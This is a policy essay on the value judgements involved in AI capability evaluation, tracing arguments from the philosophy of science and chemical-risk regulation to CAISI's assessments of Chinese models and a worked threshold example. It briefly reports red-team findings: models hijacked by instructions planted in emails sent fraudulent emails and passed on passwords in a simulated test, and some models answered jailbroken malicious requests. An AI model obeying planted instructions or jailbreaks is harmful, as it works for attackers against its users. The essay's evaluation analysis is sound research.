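Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who states that the probability is 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.9, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right that people can be 90% confident of something without first settling how confident they are. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and he admitted others, including that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability.

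Jeffrey's answer is also less convincing for an institution than for a person, because a government laboratory has to publish a number that other people will rely on. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele uses this difference between private and public decisions to revive Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

### Choices that come before a probability

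Jeffrey's scientist starts with data and works out a probability. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines how scientists get the data. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the consequences of each error. Douglas argues that scientists run this risk when they choose a method and when they classify what they see, as well as when they draw a conclusion.

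Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. American regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists have read the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists used a new classification meant to make the job clearer, still disagreed, and settled the matter by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

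A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may burden industry needlessly, while one who counts them all as harmless may leave the public exposed. Officials who receive only the totals cannot weigh these errors because they do not know which slides were borderline. Any probability calculated from the totals also depends on the pathologist's decisions, however careful the calculation.

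The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose, so that any tendency to classify borderline growths one way should affect treated and untreated animals about equally. This would not have worked fully here, because most of the borderline growths were in the two higher-dose groups, where visible liver damage could have revealed that the rats had been treated.

The study had only 50 female rats in each dose group, so a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred would have gone unnoticed. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. A finding of "no effect" at a low dose therefore depends partly on how many rats the funders were willing to pay for.

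The slides show that competent people can disagree about raw data in ways that matter for policy. They don't show that values caused the disagreement, because the classification changed between the second and third readings. Douglas's claim is mainly about what scientists ought to do when they can foresee the consequences of a mistake. She allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence themselves. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to think it is, and her argument doesn't justify a minister ordering a result.

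### Stating the uncertainty instead

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, tried to defend Jeffrey's division of labour in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He restates the critics' case as three premises. First, to be useful to policymakers, scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses, such as "dioxin causes cancer". Second, when the evidence is uncertain, they can do this only by choosing how much risk of error to tolerate. Third, neither logic nor evidence determines that choice. Betz finds the reasoning strong but denies the first premise.

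Betz replies that scientists can hedge. They could report the rat tumours as a range that covers all three readings, repeat the calculation at several significance levels, and state the result under each rival theory of how dioxin behaves at low doses. They could also make a finding conditional: "if these error rates are acceptable, then...". He does not require them to express the uncertainty as a probability, so he avoids some of Jeffrey's difficulties.

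His model is a guidance note for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors that describes six states of knowledge. At the bottom, scientists hardly understand a process and should say so. A little further up, they may know whether a quantity will rise or fall but not by how much. At the top, they can give a full probability distribution. Authors are supposed to make the most precise statement their knowledge supports.

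Douglas had already objected to this approach. She wrote that somebody still has to judge whether the estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that calling the remaining doubt unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. Such claims could be wrong in principle, but officials don't need to plan for that possibility.

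This works well for much of what an evaluation body publishes. The statement that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts includes the conditions of the test, and people who disagree completely about how much cyber risk to tolerate can all accept it.

Hedging works less well for tests that nobody ran. A laboratory can always add that a model might do better if testers put in more effort, but this is true of every model and doesn't help anyone make a decision. To say something more useful, the laboratory has to pay for that effort and choose which models and dangers to test. Betz acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources to explore every uncertainty, and he treats this as a practical obstacle to a sound ideal. That is fair as philosophy, but deciding how to use limited resources is much of an evaluation body's job.

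Officials also need results in a form they can use. The IPCC's scale reserves "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, so scientists who think the figure is near 66% have to decide whether to use the word. One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. CAISI faced the same problem when it had to decide what justified calling a Chinese model "probably" the most capable of its kind.

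Betz shows that evaluators can keep most value judgements out of the wording of a result, but he does not show that they can keep them out of the choice of which results to produce. Still, the critics' argument weakens the case for political neutrality less than it may seem to, because a convention can involve a value judgement and give the same answer under every government, as the 5% significance level has done for decades. If a body makes such choices afresh for each test, its neutrality is harder to defend, because a new government can reasonably ask who made them and why.

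### Questions science can pose but not answer

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the name "trans-science" to questions that people can put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations. He calculated that a direct experiment would need about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a very unlikely accident, such as a catastrophic nuclear reactor failure, since engineers cannot build and run enough reactors to find out.

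*Minerva*, which had published Weinberg's essay, then printed a letter, *Science and Trans-Science*, which pointed out that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot yet answer. AI evaluation has both. A laboratory could find out how much another month of elicitation would improve a model by doing the extra month's work. The chance that a model will help to cause an unprecedented disaster is closer to the kind science can never answer, like Weinberg's reactor example. Cyber tests can inform an estimate of that chance, but the estimate will rest largely on judgement, even if a measurement institute makes it.

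Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied what happens to such questions inside American regulatory agencies. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) describes agencies, companies and scientific advisers negotiating over which questions count as science. Whether a question counts as science determines whether experts or officials answer it. Jasanoff found that advice tended to hold up better when scientists and officials worked out the boundary together than when an agency insisted on a strict separation. She was describing a social process, and her account allows that some questions may be more scientific than others. But it suggests that a government cannot permanently settle the division between measurement and policy in a founding document.

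In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner accused regulators of toxic chemicals of a "science charade", in which they present policy choices as if science had dictated them. To set a limit for a chemical, an agency usually has to extrapolate from rodents on high doses to people on low ones. No available experiment can settle how to do this, yet the agency may publish the limit as though the data had produced it. Wagner thinks some officials do this without realising. Others have good reasons to do it on purpose, since American courts defer to agencies on technical questions and an official who cites the science does not have to defend an unpopular choice. The public then has trouble seeing that the agency made a policy choice.

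A body that describes everything it does as measurement may be tempted to present policy judgments as test results. If an agency announced that a model had "tested as dangerous", a reader could not tell how much of the verdict came from the test and how much from the threshold. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the score and the reason for the threshold separately.

### What an AI score stands for

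Evaluators make a further choice when they turn a broad worry into a test. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and colleagues argued in 2025 that testing generative AI resembles measurement in the social sciences, where researchers have long measured concepts such as democracy and intelligence. They recommend defining a broad concept explicitly before designing a test and scoring the results. Many AI evaluators skip the definition, so the test defines the concept by default, and people who disagree about the concept end up arguing over scores.

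In the same year, a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many had vague or disputed definitions of what they measured, and only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Such weak construct validity lets evaluators give a narrow test an impressive name.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the choice of test can affect the conclusion. CAISI examined how well the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from a Beijing company, prevent its misuse in cyberattacks. In one test, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. In another, CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's software, and it never refused. An evaluator could have reported fairly good safeguards from the first test alone, or no safeguards from the second alone. CAISI ran both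 and concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks when a request isn't openly malicious. CAISI also states that its biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

The amount of elicitation also affects scores. On two of its harder benchmarks, CAISI gave each model a budget of one million "weighted tokens" per task, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a discount. On the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from the model's developer, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The budget plays much the same role as the number of rats in the dioxin study, because too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model is Chinese, it can also make America's lead look larger than it is.

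CAISI reproduced some of the developer's scores, including one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Matching those scores is weak evidence that CAISI's tools let the model perform as well as it can on long, multi-step tasks.

Officials above the evaluation body choose which harms it tests. In December 2025 CAISI reported that it had received seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and it listed "measuring foreign political bias in models" among its initiatives. If officials had asked about political bias in general, CAISI would have had to design a different test and include American models.

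### The American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models illustrate most of these choices. The action plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI began in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models. The table compares that evaluation with CAISI's evaluations of two later models. All the Chinese models in the table have downloadable weights.

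| | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main American comparisons | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview |
| Subjects | Ability, cost, security, political narratives, adoption | Ability, cost | Ability, security, safeguards |
| Ability | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | About eight months behind | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
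| Cost | One American model 35% cheaper at a similar level | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks | No result |
| Resistance to hijacking | DeepSeek's best model 12 times more likely to obey planted instructions | No result | None of 31 public attacks worked |
| Chinese government narratives | Four times as many as American models | No result | No result |

Hijacking means planting instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, so that it works for the attacker instead of its user. In the 2025 tests, hijacked models sent fraudulent emails and passed on passwords in a simulated environment. CAISI also found that when the evaluators used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

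The eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

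CAISI had to decide which tests to include and how much each domain should count, and it gave its five domains equal weight. China's V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, but solved about 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. With equal weights, the average of the domain scores is about 83% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for V4 Pro. If only mathematics and natural science counted, the averages would be about 93% and 89%. A university that wants help with physics and an agency that worries about hackers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same scores about how far behind China is.

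The statistical method hides some of this. CAISI's model gives each AI system one ability, *θ*, and each task one difficulty, *δ*, and sets the probability of success at 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), so it cannot represent a system that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. It puts V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each plus or minus 28. Those margins reflect uncertainty about the scores given the benchmarks and weights. They do not include the effect of choosing other weights, which could move the result much further.

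In 2025, CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. That finding rested on one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI explained how it chose the comparison. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was usually cheaper, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more, even though the rule had excluded the more expensive American models.

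In the GLM-5.2 assessment, as in the Kimi K3 study, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability. It left them on when it tested how well the models resisted misuse. It added no outer safeguards to the Chinese models, because someone who downloads their weights would not have any by default. Each setting suits its question, and CAISI discloses them all. But the report shows the American models at their most capable in one part and at their safest in another, and the public can't use a version that is both.

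For the 2025 evaluation, CAISI wrote questions on politically sensitive subjects and counted how often each model's answers repeated "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The 190 questions covered China's history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated these narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Liz Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025).

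In December 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, with a larger set of questions. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned that the scores were not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

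CAISI calls this a censorship test, but it measures agreement with official claims, which is different. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings in Beijing is censored but doesn't repeat any official claims. A model may also repeat official claims without having been deliberately trained to, because they are common in the Chinese text it learned from. The difference between languages would fit that explanation, but it would also fit deliberate training aimed at Chinese users. The score doesn't distinguish between these two causes, and the distinction would matter to an official worried about foreign influence.

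### What another laboratory could check

A laboratory in Paris or Beijing could download the Chinese models and run the public benchmarks. It should get similar scores if it copied CAISI's settings, but might not if it used its own. CAISI notes that its scores on one public software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. The Chinese models' scores should therefore be politically neutral in this report's sense, provided that everyone specifies exactly what is being measured. The American models are harder to check because their developers control access and CAISI tested some in versions that the public cannot use.

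Other results rest on tests that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on them. On one of these, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores on the public software benchmark were much closer, at 74% and 81%. V4 Pro may have seen the public problems during training, or the two tests may require different skills. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because they cannot repeat the private test. But V4 Pro also trails by a large margin on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public, so the finding that it trails does not depend only on private tests.

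The narrative test would be the hardest to reproduce across a political divide. A Chinese laboratory given the questions and the marking scheme could probably count the same answers, but it would dispute the scheme, because somebody has to decide which statements are misleading. Some of those decisions concern well-documented events, and others concern claims about sovereignty or foreign policy that governments contest. CAISI put the same questions to American models, so the comparison has a baseline, but it published no matching test of agreement with the American government's positions. The results support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese official narratives more often than American models do, but not a claim about which country's models are more politically slanted overall.

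Supporters and critics of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek mostly disagreed about what it meant. A supporter quoted in Axios said it confirmed "what people have long warned" about Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had compared DeepSeek only with American models, so it had no evidence about AI from other foreign countries, such as France. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, called the evaluation a political attack and pointed out that it offered no evidence of spyware or a hidden backdoor. That is a fair objection to some of the rhetoric, but CAISI's security finding was that outsiders could easily hijack the models, which can be true of a model without a backdoor.

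The later reports make it harder to believe that CAISI simply produces the results its political superiors want. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most tests, and that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it had tested. It published both findings under the administration that had celebrated DeepSeek's failings.

CAISI's choice of questions has been less stable than its scores. It reported narrative results in September and December 2025, but its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 included none and did not explain the omission. NIST's current statement of the centre's mandate still includes "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. A later government could revive the narrative test, extend it to American models or drop it permanently without changing any score CAISI has already published.

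## The case for writing the policy choices down first

Some people accept that testing always involves policy choices, but think officials can make those choices in public before any results arrive. A company could still attack the choices, but it would have to do so before it knew its score. American regulators of toxic chemicals worked out much of this approach in the early 1980s, after years of argument about how much of their science was policy.

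### What the Red Book recommended

By 1981 companies and politicians were challenging federal decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and many other substances. The American Industrial Health Council, which spoke for manufacturers, wanted a scientific panel outside the regulatory agencies to assess the risks, and a bill in the House of Representatives proposed something similar. Congress ordered a study, and the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed a committee of fourteen, including people from a chemical company and the car workers' union. The committee's report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), is known as the Red Book.

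The committee agreed with the manufacturers that regulators should clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. If people suspect that the cost of a ban has influenced an estimate of how many cancers a chemical causes, they may stop trusting the estimate, even if they are wrong.

But the committee advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation. It had compared how four agencies arranged the work and found no clear evidence that separating the staff kept policy out of the science. Separation also had drawbacks, because assessors need to know which policies officials are considering in order to estimate people's exposure under each one, and officials need to hear directly from the assessors how uncertain an estimate is. The committee admitted that its comparison relied on judgement, since the agencies differed in their laws, staff and history. The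 comparison is therefore weak evidence against a separate measurement body, but it suggests that separation alone won't keep policy out of a result.

The committee also identified a category of choices that fall between science and risk management, which it called "risk assessment policy". Suppose an assessor has data on mice and needs an answer about people. One method converts the dose in proportion to body weight, and another in proportion to surface area. For a 25-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, the two methods give doses that differ by a factor of about 14. If the evidence doesn't favour either method, someone has to make a policy choice between them.

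The committee wanted agencies to make such choices in advance by writing inference guidelines. Each guideline would be an "explicit statement of a predetermined choice" among the methods assessors might use when data are incomplete. It might specify how to convert doses between species, or whether to give benign tumours the same weight as malignant ones. The pathologists who read the dioxin slides disagreed about something close to this question of weight. Assessors could depart from a guideline if they had good scientific evidence that a particular chemical was an exception.

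The manufacturers objected that cautious assumptions mixed regulation into science. They wanted scientists to produce a best estimate of the real risk and regulators to take over from there, much as Kratsios and McBride want NIST to measure and leave the rest to others. The committee replied that risk assessment "must always include policy", and that the important questions are which policy it includes and whether agencies apply it consistently.

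The committee also considered guidelines without any policy, which would list every scientifically plausible method and recommend none. This resembles Betz's proposal that scientists report results under each rival theory. The committee thought the range of estimates could be too wide to help anyone, because an assessment might have 40 components that each needed a choice, and even two options for each would give about a trillion combinations. Officials would then have to pick from the range case by case, so they would make the same policy choices later and less openly.

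Scientists would supply the expertise for the guidelines, but the committee insisted that "duly appointed public officials" take responsibility for the policy in them. It also wanted agencies, before each major decision, to publish a written assessment stating which conclusions came from evidence and which from policy.

### Starting from the options

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) endorsed the Red Book's scheme in 1984 and later asked the National Research Council how to improve it. The resulting report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), kept the four steps of a Red Book assessment: identifying the hazard, relating the dose to the effect, estimating exposure, and describing the overall risk. It mainly changed what happens before and after those steps.

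Under the older scheme, assessors estimated how dangerous something was and officials then considered what to do. Burke's committee wanted officials to list their options first so that assessors could compare them. Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008) describes three phases in the new framework: defining the problem and the options, carrying out the assessment, and weighing the benefits of each option. The committee thought agencies could do this without letting officials interfere in the science, provided that the agencies took precautions.

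What AI evaluators should measure depends on the decision their results will inform. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new model needs to know what kinds of network it can break into, while one deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other models. Evaluators who do not know which decision they are informing may run a good test that does not help with either one.

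Burke's committee also found that agencies were using unwritten "defaults", its term for assumptions that fill gaps in the data. One was particularly harmful, because assessors often left out chemicals that nobody had studied properly and so in effect treated them as safe. An AI evaluation body that reports only on dangers for which it has a benchmark similarly risks implying that a model is safe in every other respect. The committee recommended replacing implicit defaults with explicit ones, setting a standard of evidence for departing from them, and calculating how much each departure changed the result.

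The EPA's experience also shows how slow this can be. According to the National Research Council, many assessments were taking 10 to 20 years, partly because of arguments about when to abandon a default. The EPA had been working on trichloroethylene, a common groundwater contaminant, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010, so officials had to make decisions about it in the meantime.

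### Decision rules

Assessors use inference guidelines to get from incomplete data to an estimate. Officials then need to turn that uncertain estimate into a verdict. Metrologists have worked out how to do this in detail because they face the same problem whenever a law sets a limit. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), whose members regulate measurements such as those made by shop scales.

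A decision rule is a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The simplest is to accept the item if the measured value is within the limit. For example, if waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, a reading of 9.9 passes. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of mistakes. When a reading is very close to the limit, the chance of a mistake can be as high as 50%.

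A guard band reduces one kind of mistake by moving the limit for readings away from the legal limit. If the laboratory accepts only readings below 9, it will pass fewer bad samples but fail more good ones. To choose the band's width, suppose the legal limit is *T*, the best estimate is *y* and its standard uncertainty is *u*. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the chance that the true value is within the limit is Φ((*T* − *y*)/*u*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Since Φ(1.645) is 95%, an item that only just passes with a guard band of 1.645*u* has a 95% chance of being within the limit.

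No formula can determine whether 95% is the right figure. OIML calls the choices of limits, for both the true value and the reading, "business or policy decisions" and leaves them out of the guide.

Ordinary testing companies publish their decision rules. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) tells customers that the company uses simple acceptance without a guard band and ignores measurement uncertainty, unless a standard or the customer requires otherwise. The method it follows relies on good instruments and controlled conditions to keep that uncertainty small. The rule would be incomplete without such safeguards, and *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British laboratory accreditation body UKAS, explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. AI evaluators have more reason to state how they handle uncertainty, since theirs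 is often large.

### A worked example

Suppose a government decides to restrict any model that can solve more than 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. Evaluators draw 276 tasks at random from that class, and the model solves 127 of them, or 46%. The standard uncertainty is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 276) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The evaluators can now calculate the chance that the model's true success rate is above the threshold. They use a normal approximation and a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the test. The threshold is 0.04 above the score, or 1.33 standard uncertainties, so the chance is 1 − Φ(1.33), or about 9%. The evaluators need no opinion about the harm from cyberattacks to calculate this, so the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted works up to this point.

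But the 9% depends on the flat prior. If the developer's previous model led the evaluators to expect a success rate of 40%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, combining that expectation with the new score would give an estimate of about 44%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold would fall to about 1.5%. A company will want whichever prior clears its model, so the evaluators should choose one before the test, even though the choice isn't obviously political.

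Two reasonable rules for turning this result into a verdict give different verdicts. Under simple acceptance, the model passes because 46% is below 50%. A guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties lowers the highest passing score to about 45.1%, so the model fails under that rule. The critics of pure measurement are right about this step, because a laboratory that announces that the model is "below the threshold" has chosen a rule, whether or not it realises it.

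Officials can make that choice by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a real danger is *R* times as harmful as a false alarm, and that the chance of a real danger is *p*. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is *pR* if officials leave the model alone and 1 − *p* if they restrict it. They should therefore restrict the model when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *R*). That threshold is 4.8% if a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 16.7% if it is 5 times as harmful.

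At 9%, a government that uses a ratio of 20 should restrict the model, and one that uses a ratio of 5 should not. The two governments can accept the same score and still disagree about whether to restrict the model. The ratio expresses inductive risk as a single number, which officials can publish and voters can criticise.

The usual rules also imply a ratio between how bad the two mistakes are. Using a guard band that allows a 5% chance of missing a danger implies that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while using simple acceptance implies that the two are equally bad. A laboratory that adopts either rule because it is customary has therefore accepted a ratio it may never have considered.

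Now suppose the evaluators quadruple the number of tasks to 1,104 and the model again solves 46%. The standard uncertainty halves to 0.015, and the chance that the true rate is above 50% falls to about 0.4%. Both governments should now leave the model alone. This supports the case for a body that only measures, because better measurement has removed a political disagreement without anyone changing their mind about costs. It won't always do so, because a model with a true rate of 49.9% would need an enormous number of tasks.

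Finally, suppose another team spends a month improving the model's instructions and tools, and the model then solves 55% of the tasks. The chance that it is above the threshold is now over 99.9%. No number of extra tasks would have revealed this, because the earlier tests measured what the model could do with less help.

| | Score | Standard uncertainty | Chance of being above 50% | Simple acceptance | Guard band | Missed danger costs 5 times as much | Missed danger costs 20 times as much |
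|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 276 tasks | 46% | 0.03 | 9% | Pass | Fail | Leave alone | Restrict |
| 1,104 tasks | 46% | 0.015 | 0.4% | Pass | Pass | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 1,104 tasks, better elicitation | 55% | 0.015 | Over 99.9% | Fail | Fail | Restrict | Restrict |

The last step supports Douglas's point that important choices come before anyone calculates a probability. It also limits what a decision rule can do. The formulas in the OIML guide assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. AI evaluators know that weak elicitation makes scores too low, but they usually don't know by how much.

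Officials and evaluators could handle this with an inference guideline. They might assume, based on how much earlier models improved with extra work, that the next one would gain 5 points, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points. In the test with 1,104 tasks, this would raise the estimate from 46% to 51% and the combined uncertainty to √(0.015² + 0.05²), or about 0.052. The chance of being above the threshold would be 58%. With only 276 tasks it would be 57%, so quadrupling the number of tasks would barely change the result. The assumption about elicitation would determine the verdict, and a developer could reasonably demand the evidence for it.

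### Whether officials will state the costs

A minister who publishes a ratio of 20 is telling the public that the government will tolerate up to a 4.8% chance of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted. If such a model later helps someone attack a hospital, opponents will quote the figure. The minister may prefer to say that the experts found the model safe, the temptation Wagner described in her work on toxic chemicals.

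Officials might be more willing to state a confidence level than a ratio, because "we must be 95% sure" sounds prudent. It has nearly the same effect as a ratio of 19. But a confidence level also looks technical, so officials may leave it to the laboratory, and then no accountable person will have made the choice.

Evaluators could also publish the ratio at which the decision changes. In the first test it is about 10, so anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm should want a restriction. No minister would have to commit to a number. But if officials choose a ratio only after seeing the result, they can choose one that suits a favoured company, which writing the rule first was meant to prevent.

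Writing the rule first may also do less to keep it fair in AI than it does with chemicals. The Red Book committee was considering agencies that had to evaluate hundreds of substances, so few companies could tell whether a general rule about tumours would help or hurt them overall. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and they know roughly how their models score, as do many officials. A threshold of 50% may look impartial even when everyone involved knows which company it will catch. Writing the rule early still stops officials from adjusting it after each test, but it can't guarantee that they chose it fairly.

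### Rules that age

Dow Chemical complained in the late 1970s that guidelines would stop regulators from using the latest science. The Red Book committee took the worry seriously and recommended regular reviews, but it also described a case in which a written rule had advanced the science. A written rule gives critics something definite to challenge. In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a particular mathematical model for estimating cancer risk at low doses. Scientists criticised it, and within about seven years agencies had largely moved on to other models. The debate also helped prompt an experiment on 24,000 mice.

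AI thresholds may become outdated much faster. Developers can train models on published test tasks, so a score of 50% may come to mean less than it did when officials chose it. Defenders may also fix the weaknesses that made the tasks dangerous. Thresholds based on training computation can become outdated too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a newer model below the threshold can be as capable as one that was above it when the law passed. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law.

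Frequent changes also cause problems. The National Research Council pointed out that flexible guidelines are less predictable and easier to apply inconsistently. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, tried to avoid these problems by adopting detailed cancer guidelines as a formal regulation. It issued the final rule in January 1980, after three years of work and a record of more than 250,000 pages. Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter as president a year later. By 1983 OSHA had still not applied the guidelines, and its new leaders were reconsidering parts of them. A group of agencies that had agreed on shared guidelines in 1979 disbanded in 1981.

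Writing down the policy choices did not protect them from a new government, and perhaps it shouldn't, since voters may have wanted different choices. The committee hoped only that guidelines clearly separating policy from science would show a new government which parts it may change and which it should not change for political reasons. In the worked example, a new president could replace the ratio of 20 with 5, and the evaluators could issue a new verdict from the same 46%. OSHA's guidelines are a poor test of this hope because the agency never used them.

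### What AI frameworks publish

No major government framework for advanced AI appears to publish a complete decision rule, meaning a threshold, a way of treating uncertainty, and a tolerated chance of error. The US threshold for cyber capability is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is part of a complete rule. British and American assessments of particular models report scores and often uncertainty, but generally have no threshold to apply.

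The EU has published more of its policy choices. For the computing threshold, the Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. This resembles simple acceptance with a cap on uncertainty, but it applies to the amount of computing rather than to what a model can do. For dangerous capabilities, the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to define levels of risk and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for problems such as weak elicitation. It is effectively a guard band, but the code does not specify its width. Each company sets its own criteria, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

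Companies have also applied cautious rules without giving numbers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons such as pathogens. Like a guard band, this rule puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, but an outsider could not calculate how much evidence would have been enough to rule it out.

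A complete rule could be short. For the worked example, a government might announce that it will restrict any model with more than a 4.8% chance of solving over half of a defined pool of tasks, and state the prior, the effort to be spent on elicitation and the allowance for further improvement. It would also need to say when it will review the rule. Rules for uplift would be harder to write, because evaluators have to compare people who use a model with people who don't, and both groups vary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence) is still a draft, so outsiders can argue for decision rules in the final version.

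## The case for control by elected officials

Whoever writes the rule that evaluators apply decides how much danger other people will live with, for example by choosing between a ratio of 20 and a ratio of 5. The Red Book committee wanted public officials to take responsibility for such decisions. Supporters of democratic control go further and say that if value judgements also enter the design of a test, as Rudner and Douglas argued, elected officials and their appointees should supervise the testing too.

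### From voters to the laboratory

Federal purchasing shows that a laboratory can exercise public power without legal authority. If officials routinely follow the laboratory's findings, its staff are in effect governing. Voters can remove a president who tolerates too much or too little danger, but they cannot remove the laboratory's staff for doing the same.

American lawyers make a constitutional version of this argument. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a reason. The ruling relies on James Madison's view that officials of every grade should depend on the president, and the president on the community. The court also doubted that freeing officials from the president makes them neutral experts, since it often just leaves them more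 subservient to Congress. The battery dispute gives this some support, because twenty-eight senators wrote to the bureau about one small manufacturer's powder.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the idea of technical experts neutrally charting the nation's path had begun to look "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. The ACLJ, a conservative legal group, complains in *Supreme Court Just Dismantled Deep State’s Constitutional Shield* of "unelected agency officials" whom presidents could not properly control. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who lost the case, had argued that independence lets officials decide "on the merits, about the facts", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

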